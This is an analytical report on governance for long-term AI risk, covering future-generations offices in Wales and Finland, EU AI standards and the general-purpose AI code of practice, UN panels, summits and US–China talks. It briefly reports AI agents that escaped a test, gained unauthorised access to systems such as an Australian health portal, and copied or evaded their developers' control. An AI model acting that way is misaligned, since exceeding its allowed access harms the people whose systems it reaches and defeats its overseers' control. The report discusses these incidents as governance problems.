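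The best-known decision credited to the Welsh commissioner is the 2019 cancellation of a motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, had opposed the road, while a planning inspector had recommended building it. First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected it because of the cost, and said he would have rejected it on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. Howe's opposition may have strengthened the environmental case, but the cost alone was enough to stop the road. The 2015 law that created her office also put duties on ministers, so it could have influenced Drakeford even without a commissioner.

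In 2023, the researcher Moritz von Knebel compared such offices and rated the Welsh one the best. The rating counted an office's longevity along with its power and impartiality. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* supports giving future generations political representation but says the value of such broad reforms is very hard to establish.

### Were the most powerful offices weakened first?

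John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that offices with a veto, or something close to one, are currently too partisan to survive an election. Their conclusion fits how long the offices have lasted. Israel's commission lasted five years and Hungary's independent ombudsman less than four, while the Finnish committee has existed for more than 30 years and the Welsh office for more than ten. But these are only four cases, and both closures have other possible explanations.

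In Israel, legislators complained about the commission's cost and its authority to interfere in their work. One member of parliament objected that an outsider was deciding "what is good and what is bad" instead of providing facts and a range of views. An office with no power to delay bills could have provoked the same objection. The Finnish committee avoids this objection because its members are legislators.

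Hungary's ombudsman lost his independence when a new constitution created a single ombudsman for fundamental rights. A deputy took over the work on future generations but could not use most of the old powers alone. The government that wrote the constitution had a two-thirds majority and also abolished the separate ombudsman for minorities. Fülöp's powers may have made his office unwelcome, but a weaker office would probably have lost its independence in the same reform.

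Purely advisory bodies also close. The Office of Technology Assessment had no power to delay bills, and Congress shut it down after 23 years. Britain's AI Council, which could also only advise, lasted about four years.

Koskimaa and Raunio nevertheless think that Finland's committee has lasted partly because it threatens nobody. It still had opponents at first. The United Nations University attributes the committee's permanent status to its effectiveness, but parliament's constitutional law committee voted 13 to 4 against making it permanent, and the full parliament approved the change by only 96 votes to 73. Since then, politicians have had few reasons to attack it because it costs little and blocks nothing, and nobody wants to oppose "the future" in public.

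The committee's harmlessness also limits its influence. Between 2000 and 2018, it issued 82 statements to other parliamentary committees, and only one concerned legislation. Tynkkynen, writing as a committee member in *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, says that some MPs consider it second tier and asks whether it has any impact. Its detailed reports tend to get little attention in parliament, which is further reason to doubt that swamped officials would read a new research institute's work.

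A power to delay bills therefore probably shortens an office's life, though offices without that power can also be short-lived. The Welsh arrangement, in which public bodies can refuse advice but must explain why, looks like the most promising compromise. It resembles the EU scientific panel's right to have its alerts assessed. But Labour led the Welsh government from the office's creation until at least the May 2026 election, so the office did not have to survive a change of governing party in those years.

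### Their work on AI

Hungary's and Israel's independent offices ended before frontier AI existed, so their lack of work on it isn't evidence of whether such offices help. Finland's committee has at least held hearings. In February 2026, it took evidence on "threats and opportunities of AI" while examining the government's scenarios for the years to 2045. Finnish Parliament's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026), the minutes for 25 February, lists written evidence from a University of Helsinki researcher and a specialist at the national emergency supply agency, among others. Two days later, the committee heard academics from the universities of Vaasa and Jyväskylä, according to its minutes (Finnish Parliament, 2026).

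The Finnish Parliament's employment committee also examined the scenarios. Its opinion, *Valiokunnan lausunto TyVL 1/2026 vp* (2026), focused on AI and working life, including the skills people will need and how companies already use the technology. Ordinary committees can therefore take an interest in AI's future without a special office. The Committee for the Future can look further ahead and consider dangers that do not belong to any one ministry.

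In the later debate on the scenarios, the Committee for the Future asked for a more systematic assessment of how likely each scenario was and how much it would matter, to make foresight more useful for practical decisions (Finnish Parliament, *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd*, 2026). This would help with AI in particular. A minister who learns only that people might lose control of advanced AI by 2045 cannot compare that danger with a pandemic or a war. A rough probability would at least give the minister an estimate to question.

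These hearings count as attention, but no AI law, budget request or binding resolution is confirmed to have followed from them. No change to an AI decision is confirmed in Wales either, though a commissioner there could ask public bodies how they are preparing for more capable AI, and those bodies would have to answer. Neither the Welsh government nor Finland's committee can set rules for the American companies that build most frontier models, so their most useful contribution may be helping their own countries prepare.

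### The UN Declaration on Future Generations

The United Nations tried to spread some of these ideas in September 2024, when its members adopted the non-binding Declaration on Future Generations alongside the Pact for the Future. Its commitments, some of which appear in Solidarity Action Network's *Towards Long Term Governance*, include forward-looking impact assessments, better analysis of future risks and coordination across government. The assessments resemble John and MacAskill's posterity statements, but governments face no penalty for failing to write them.

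The declaration also took note of a proposal for a UN special envoy for future generations. It is unconfirmed whether the secretary-general, António Guterres, has appointed one. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so the decision may pass to his successor. An envoy could raise long-term risks with governments but would have no authority to make them act.

So far, the declaration counts as endorsement. The governments that adopted it agreed to review progress at a General Assembly meeting in the session that begins in September 2028. They will probably list strategies and councils, some of which they would have created anyway. A bill or budget that a government changed after assessing its effects on future people would be more informative, with a dated draft to show what the government had planned before.

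## How do long-term risks enter technical standards and codes of practice?

Technical standards and codes of practice can specify which tests an AI developer should run. The Welsh commissioner and Finland's committee can ask how people might lose control of AI, but they cannot prescribe tests. A standard is a document in which experts agree how to make, test or manage something, and a code of practice is a set of commitments that companies sign.

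The European Union's code of practice for the most powerful AI models requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models. A team of independent experts wrote it in just over nine months. The EU's standards committee took nearly 41 months to get one technical standard recognised under the AI Act, and that standard deals with quality management.

### From proposal to published standard

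The members of a formal standards body are usually national organisations, such as DIN in Germany, which choose which experts to send. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write most European standards. The table follows one of these, EN 18286, the first European standard written for the AI Act. It describes the quality management system that a supplier of high-risk AI needs.

| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
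|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Someone asks for a standard and the members agree to start | European Commission request, 22 May 2023 |
| Drafting | A working group revises the text until no important group still objects | Working group on operational aspects |
| Enquiry | National bodies publish the draft, collect comments and vote | Began 30 October 2025 |
| Final ballot | National bodies accept or reject the finished text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
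| Publication | National bodies adopt and sell the standard | July 2026 |
| Legal recognition (EU only) | The Commission checks the text and cites it in the Official Journal | October 2026 |

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* gives the starting date, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence* give the voting dates. The draft went to enquiry seven weeks after its due date of 10 September 2025, but most of the time had already gone to drafting, which took more than two years.

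Voting rules at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) encourage cautious drafting. A draft passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 countries vote, 11 can block a text that the other 29 support. Working groups therefore try to resolve every serious objection before a vote, and a clause about AI systems that do not exist yet is likely to raise some.

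### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Standards are voluntary, but EU law makes it risky not to follow them. Since 1985, EU product laws have generally contained only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. According to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, a standard becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect if the Commission requests it, approves the result and cites it in the Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

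Article 17 of the AI Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to have a quality management system. If the company follows the standard EN 18286, an inspector who thinks the system is inadequate has to show why, but if it designs its own system, the company has to prove that it is adequate. Most companies will prefer to leave the burden of proof with the inspector, so the choices of the committee that writes the standard can matter almost as much as the legislators'.

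The EU's Court of Justice has accepted much of this reasoning. In 2016 it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the Commission had to disclose them in the public interest. The Commission can reject a finished standard, but says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content. It could also write its own "common specifications", though in February it had no plans to.

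### Three years for one standard

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission asked them to deliver standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, education and policing, by April 2025. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail, the structure and how the standards fitted together.

That autumn CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to save time. A draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the separate final ballot, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. The record for EN 18286, however, lists a final ballot. The Commission cited the standard in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, calls it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Harmonised standards on subjects such as data, human oversight and accuracy are still to come.

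A standards committee can also delay a law by finishing its work late. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed most of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* lists unfinished standards and the late appointment of national authorities among the reasons. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the standards had to be ready first. The article also reports that large technology companies had been lobbying for easier rules.

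The rules for general-purpose models, large models usable for many different tasks, did not depend on JTC 21 and were not delayed. As a result, the AI Act's rules on loss of control took effect well before most of its rules on biased hiring software.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. National governments and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the governments agreed on a text that left the details of most duties for these models for later. Parliament's June 2023 version put duties directly on developers of what it called foundation models.

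In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties proposed for AI models in the EU AI Act with self-regulation through codes of conduct. A compromise that December kept binding duties but put the heaviest ones only on models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models have to evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act left the details to a code of practice, a softer instrument like the one the three governments had wanted, which developers can use to show that they comply with the law.

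Loss of control entered the EU AI Act through a recital, a passage that explains a law but does not bind anyone. Recital 110 lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the declaration that governments signed at Britain's Bletchley summit about a month before the December compromise. This is a good example of text tracing, because the wording is too unusual for coincidence and the recital itself points to an international source. The matching wording doesn't show who brought the phrase to Brussels, or whether negotiators would otherwise have expressed the same concern in their own words.

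### How loss of control survived the drafts

The AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, including Yoshua Bengio, who had publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment on the code, but they did not vote on it, so no national delegation could block a clause. Work began on 30 September 2024, the first draft came out in November, and the final code was published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

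The chairs changed the list of risks that every developer covered by the safety chapter must assess.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber attacks | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed as harmful manipulation |
| AI that automates AI research | Listed | Part of loss of control |
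| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Not listed, though developers must consider risks to fundamental rights |

The final code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication and models that improve other models, so recursive self-improvement is still covered. Few legal texts deal as specifically with AI that escapes its developer. If a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the company's systems, the developer has five days to send the AI Office a first report.

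Discrimination, a present harm, was dropped from the list, and human rights groups objected. The British government similarly dropped bias from its AI institute's work. Long-term risks may have stayed in both cases because they seemed more relevant to national security and less tied to existing party disputes.

The final text also leaves developers some discretion. They must use outside evaluators unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They publish summaries of their safety plans only when necessary to address a systemic risk. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them to the AI Office.

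Industry had several ways to influence these choices. Campaign groups complained that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The American government also wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the code. It is unconfirmed which changes, if any, resulted from this pressure.

The code process was probably receptive to concern about loss of control, because the recital alone put no specific duty on anyone. But Senator Wiener amended SB 53 in California on 9 July 2025, the day before the final code appeared, and his law also covers models that evade their developer's control. California had no such process, so the idea's progress there weakens the case that the European chairs were essential.

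### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way. Signing gives a company a method of showing compliance that the Commission has already accepted, but not the full presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

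The Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for inadequate safety measures, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A company with €50 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic tell the Commission about incidents before making them public |
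| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin |
| Late August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 9 October | Virkkunen names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends both companies further questions about escaped models |

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* is the source for the early briefings. Sources differ on the date of the first requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some of these requests were about safety. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, so not all early enforcement concerned long-term risk.

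The requests are a sign that the duties are being implemented, because officials are spending time on them and companies have replied. But Virkkunen told journalists in November that the AI Office was still analysing the first replies and could open investigations later, ECO reported. No fine, order to change a model or removal from the market has been confirmed under these rules.

Companies might also challenge the AI Office's authority over the incidents it is asking about. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court rejected that reading, the code might not cover the period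 when a developer first learns that it cannot control a model.

Officials also depend on what developers choose to tell them. Virkkunen said companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three AI policy groups, along with researchers and members of the European Parliament, complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example by verifying how much computing power a company used.

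### What ISO and NIST texts contain about advanced AI

ISO and the IEC, its partner for electrical standards, have run an international committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. Its texts contain little about AI more capable than today's. *ISO/IEC 22989*, a 2022 standard on terminology, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, but leaves open whether such AI is feasible. *ISO/IEC TS 8200*, from 2024, covers the controllability of automated systems, including how a person takes over from one. Its guidance is useful for a self-driving vehicle, but much less so for a model that conceals what it is doing.

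The committee's best-known standard, *ISO/IEC 42001* (2023), describes how an organisation should manage AI. An auditor can certify a company against it, but it sets no limit on the capabilities of the company's models. The Commission also judged it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because the two texts define risk differently. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well and still expose other people to harm.

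In the United States, the standards agency NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, two years after Congress ordered it in the annual defence act. NIST collected comments on drafts but held no national ballot. The framework is voluntary and organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One demanding sentence advises that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage those risks. The framework provides no test for when to stop, so a developer can endorse this advice without ever acting on it.

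NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI is more detailed but focuses on nearer-term risks. It lists 12, including help with biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control, which the European code names, is not among them. The profile covers only risks with existing evidence, so it leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. A separate draft from the institute now called CAISI covers misuse of powerful models.

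These American texts can still acquire legal force if legislators refer to them. Colorado's original AI Act gave companies a defence if they followed NIST's framework or *ISO/IEC 42001*, and a Texas law gives a similar one to those that follow the generative AI profile. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards in their safety plans. If NIST wrote a standard on loss of control, these developers would have to say what they had done in response, even without a new vote in the legislature.

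### Are standards bodies a good home for long-term proposals?

Supporters of working through technical standards and codes expect the process to be less partisan than a legislature. They are partly right, though mainly while the work doesn't burden anyone powerful. Colorado's Democrats and Texas's Republicans both relied on NIST. The agency published its framework under President Biden, and it has outlasted his presidency, while his executive order did not. But President Trump, in his July 2025 AI plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Opposition to the European code has been international rather than partisan, and Soares reports that Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it fined Google under another digital law.

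A common objection is that standards only write down what good companies already do. The generative AI profile supports this, since it excluded future risks for lack of evidence. The Commission's criteria for harmonised standards also support it, because they call for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A committee can meet those criteria for a system's error rate, but not yet for the probability that a model will resist being shut down, since researchers have no accepted way to measure that probability.

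However, existing practice sometimes already covers future risks. Before drafting of the European code began, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies on dangerous capabilities in future models, and the chairs could build on them. Practice can also come from other fields. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses lessons from other safety-critical industries to interpret the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. A cyber security standard from ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, combines established methods with measures for dangers specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026).

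The ETSI standard also shows that a formal body can work quickly when someone brings it a finished text. The standard grew out of a code that the British government published in January 2025, and it was adopted about a year later. Advocates who want a standards body to address loss of control would probably do best to bring a draft and a test that other laboratories can repeat.

They would also need people who can attend for years. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* summarises Corporate Europe Observatory's figures for 143 JTC 21 members, of whom 55 percent represented companies or consultancies, 16 percent came from universities and 9 percent represented civil society. The Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. Both sets of figures could be roughly right if some of the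 independents are consultants. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian member describes helping to draft these standards while advising clients on the same law.

Reading a draft standard can cost money. DIN (2026) charged from €149.80 for the German edition of draft EN 18286. The EU offsets some of the imbalance with grants of about €4.2 million a year to four groups that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. These grants cover all standards work, not only AI. The small business group chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286. But none of the four has long-term risk as its main concern, and companies have little commercial reason to ask for a standard that would stop them from building a product.

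The objection about authority is harder to answer. The Commission describes standardisation as "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". That is a reasonable way to choose the format of an incident report, but not to decide how large a risk of catastrophe the public should accept. The European code's chairs were not elected either, and they left that decision to the developers, under the AI Office's supervision. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk itself and leave a standards body to decide only how to measure it.

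More openness would help outsiders see when technical choices become political ones. JTC 21 does not publish its minutes, and its members may not reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission refuses to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 because they would exclude the companies whose knowledge the committee needs. On 27 November, after an inquiry of more than a year, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency but cannot force it to comply (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

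## What can international bodies take up?

The EU can fine a developer that sells AI in Europe, but an AI agent that escapes from a test in one country can reach computers in any other. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. International bodies can help with such problems by assessing evidence, convening governments, and binding them to common rules. Long-term risks have gained the most traction in the assessments. Governments endorsed warnings of severe harm at summits in 2023 and 2024 but have since agreed on much vaguer language. No treaty limits the development of dangerous AI.

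### Two scientific reports

Two groups of scientists now assess AI for governments. One writes a series of reports requested by the countries that met at Bletchley in 2023. The latest is Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The other group is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
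|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio | 40 members, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate an adviser | The General Assembly approves the members |
| Final say over the text | The authors | The panel |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
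| Latest edition | 3 February 2026 | Preliminary report, 1 July 2026 |

The UN panel chose its approach carefully because its members had to be acceptable to the whole General Assembly. They were selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), and represent 37 nationalities, including two Americans and two Chinese. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. That same month, the United States declined to back the second edition of the safety report, although it had backed the first.

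Both groups treat loss of control as a serious possibility, though the safety report notes that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that the risk grows significantly as people let AI agents do more on their own, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also connected the risk with recursive self-improvement. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make control harder.

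The UN panel's discussion is short, though. Most of the eight sections of its main findings deal with other subjects, such as unequal access, misinformation and children's rights. The General Assembly also limited the panel to civilian matters, so it could not cover military AI. Its members took this to exclude some uses of chemical and biological technology, while the safety report covers both chemical and biological weapons.

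The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio helped lead both and the UN panel cites the safety report among its sources.

### Should governments approve the text?

Neither group lets governments edit its findings, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does to some extent. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

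Governments find it harder to dismiss a summary they have approved. In 2015, governments asked the IPCC to study the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming, and it reported in 2018. The next year, Britain's official climate advisers relied on that report when they recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and the target became law within two months.

But approval lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014, they cut several graphs of emissions by countries' income level from an IPCC summary, although the graphs stayed in the full report. Approval is also slow, and an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, six years would bring about ten doublings, so AI could handle tasks roughly 1,000 times as long by the time the next report appeared.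 Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a six-year cycle would be too slow for AI.

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in a Council on Foreign Relations article that those countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more involvement in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. In an essay on the reading list of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence.

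A compromise would let governments choose some of the questions and require them to respond publicly to the findings, but would not let them change the text. The Welsh commissioner for future generations and the EU's scientific panel already have a right to a response. Governments would probably feel less committed to the findings than if they had approved them line by line.

### Have governments used the findings?

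There is little evidence that either report changed a decision, and most of it concerns the safety report. According to a summary of a July 2026 meeting at Brookings, the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 drew on the safety report and the state's own expert report. But Senator Wiener had already proposed incident reporting in SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before even an interim version of the safety report appeared. The report may still have helped to define which incidents count.

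Participants in the same meeting said that the safety report's three risk categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and influence how people in China track risks. A match would be useful evidence, but the summary does not name the law, so the match is unconfirmed.

No law, budget or treaty text is confirmed to have relied on the UN panel's report in its first five months. Several participants thought it had at least given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use and govern AI). The report is probably most useful to governments with few experts of their own. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and some of their officials may have no other source of advice on loss of control over AI.

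The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its next annual report in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. By then, it should be easier to check whether any government has cited the first one when asking for money or drafting a rule.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also discussed AI at four summits, starting with Bletchley. More of them signed the final texts over time, but the texts became much less specific about severe risks.

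| Summit | What governments agreed about severe risk | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risks include models that evade human oversight or copy themselves | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | No warning of catastrophe, only a reference to the earlier summits | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK |
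| New Delhi, February 2026 | A general call for secure and trustworthy AI | More than 80 countries, including the US and China |

(The Seoul entry describes the ministers' statement. A smaller group of leaders signed a separate declaration.)

Governments may have weakened the texts partly to win more signatures, but the US government also changed in January 2025, and France and India had chosen different themes for their summits. The milder wording in Paris did not persuade the United States or Britain to sign. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security.

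The early summits still had some effect. Besides the safety report, Bletchley produced the phrase "unintended issues of control", which ended up in the EU's AI Act. At Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised that before the Paris summit they would publish plans for handling severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold they had set.

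Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published written safety plans before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt theirs. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published plans in the first half of February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, and that timing is hard to explain without the deadline set at Seoul. Seoul is therefore the best evidence that a summit can take up a long-term proposal. California and the EU later required written safety plans by law, though legislators could have got the idea from the earliest plans rather than from Seoul.

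Governments were less successful at keeping their own promises. At Seoul, ministers planned to develop proposals for thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe before the next summit, but the Paris statement contained none. The network of public testing institutes that grew out of Seoul continued, but its members dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. The scientists' safety report came out about two weeks before the New Delhi summit to inform the discussions there, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), but the summit's declaration does not obviously reflect its findings.

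### The Geneva dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. It was the first forum on the subject open to every country under a General Assembly mandate and drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

The dialogue ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of AI governance but no binding commitments, judging by Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The lack of commitments was partly by design, because the General Assembly had asked the co-chairs for a summary instead of a negotiated agreement. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reported that one of the co-chairs, Estonia's Rein Tammsaar, called the risks "very real" but did not want governments to stop innovation.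 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on children's safety at the opening.

The EJIL: Talk! article, by legal scholars, found very little in the governments' statements about a forum that could prevent AI from endangering peace or security. Governments also disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on them, but the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. The most common theme in the statements was access to the technology.

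In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 countries "almost impossible". Baerbock advised governments to act in smaller groups without waiting for everyone.

Some international bodies already take up AI policy, but severe risk is not their main subject. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Brookings reports that no Western country and few African ones took part, and that speakers at its meeting thought the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that mainly aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

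The Geneva dialogue shows attention to long-term AI policy but very little endorsement of particular proposals. The General Assembly has authorised only one more meeting, in New York. More than 500 of the 1,500 written submissions before Geneva asked for the process to continue, which suggests people value the forum even though it has decided little.

### The US–China channel

Together, the United States and China can do more about frontier AI than most larger groups of countries, because their companies develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about incidents.

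*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements in which the White House called the two governments' talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. President Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the American title does not mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss systems that exceed human ability.

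Neither the US nor China has announced when their AI incident channel will start, which incidents it will cover or what information they will share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital.

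The channel would work best in a case like the July attack on Hugging Face, but with a Chinese company as the victim. An early call from Washington could then keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack by the US government. In July, though, OpenAI did not realise at first that its agents were probably responsible, and no federal law required it to tell anyone. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Congress is still debating such a requirement.

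The next round of talks was due in November, but as of early December there is no confirmation that it took place or that the channel is working, so the agreement counts as endorsement. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The dialogue at least doesn't require either side to slow down, which makes it easier to maintain than a pause would be.

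### Why treaties have gone least far

A treaty on severe AI risk would need the consent of the countries it would restrict most. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 percent. If the other 191 UN members all signed without them, the treaty would cover at most a tenth of that computing power and would not restrict most frontier AI.

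In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's task force, has also rejected a pause. Even if a president wanted a treaty, two thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it.

Limits on AI would also be harder for inspectors to verify than limits on missiles. A data centre looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or running a chatbot, and developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing power. A government that cannot detect cheating has good reason to fear being the only one to comply.

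One binding AI treaty exists. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that promotes human rights, opened it for signature in September 2024. It mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national security, and lets each country choose how to apply its principles to private companies. It got this far partly because it avoids limits on the most capable models.

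In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and experts, including Nobel Prize winners, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, no such agreement is in sight.

### What conditional treaties try to solve

Some treaty proposals delay burdensome duties until a specified event occurs, to make signing easier. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, has proposed a treaty under which countries would halt the most dangerous training if public testing institutes found the risk of losing control too high.

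Such a trigger lets governments that disagree about the danger accept the same text. Suppose a pause would cost a country $100 billion, and its government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that tests will ever require one. An unconditional pause would cost the full $100 billion, but the conditional version has an expected cost of $10 billion. A government that considers the danger imaginary would expect the conditional version to cost almost nothing. One that thinks the danger is likely would expect a higher cost, but would also value the protection more.

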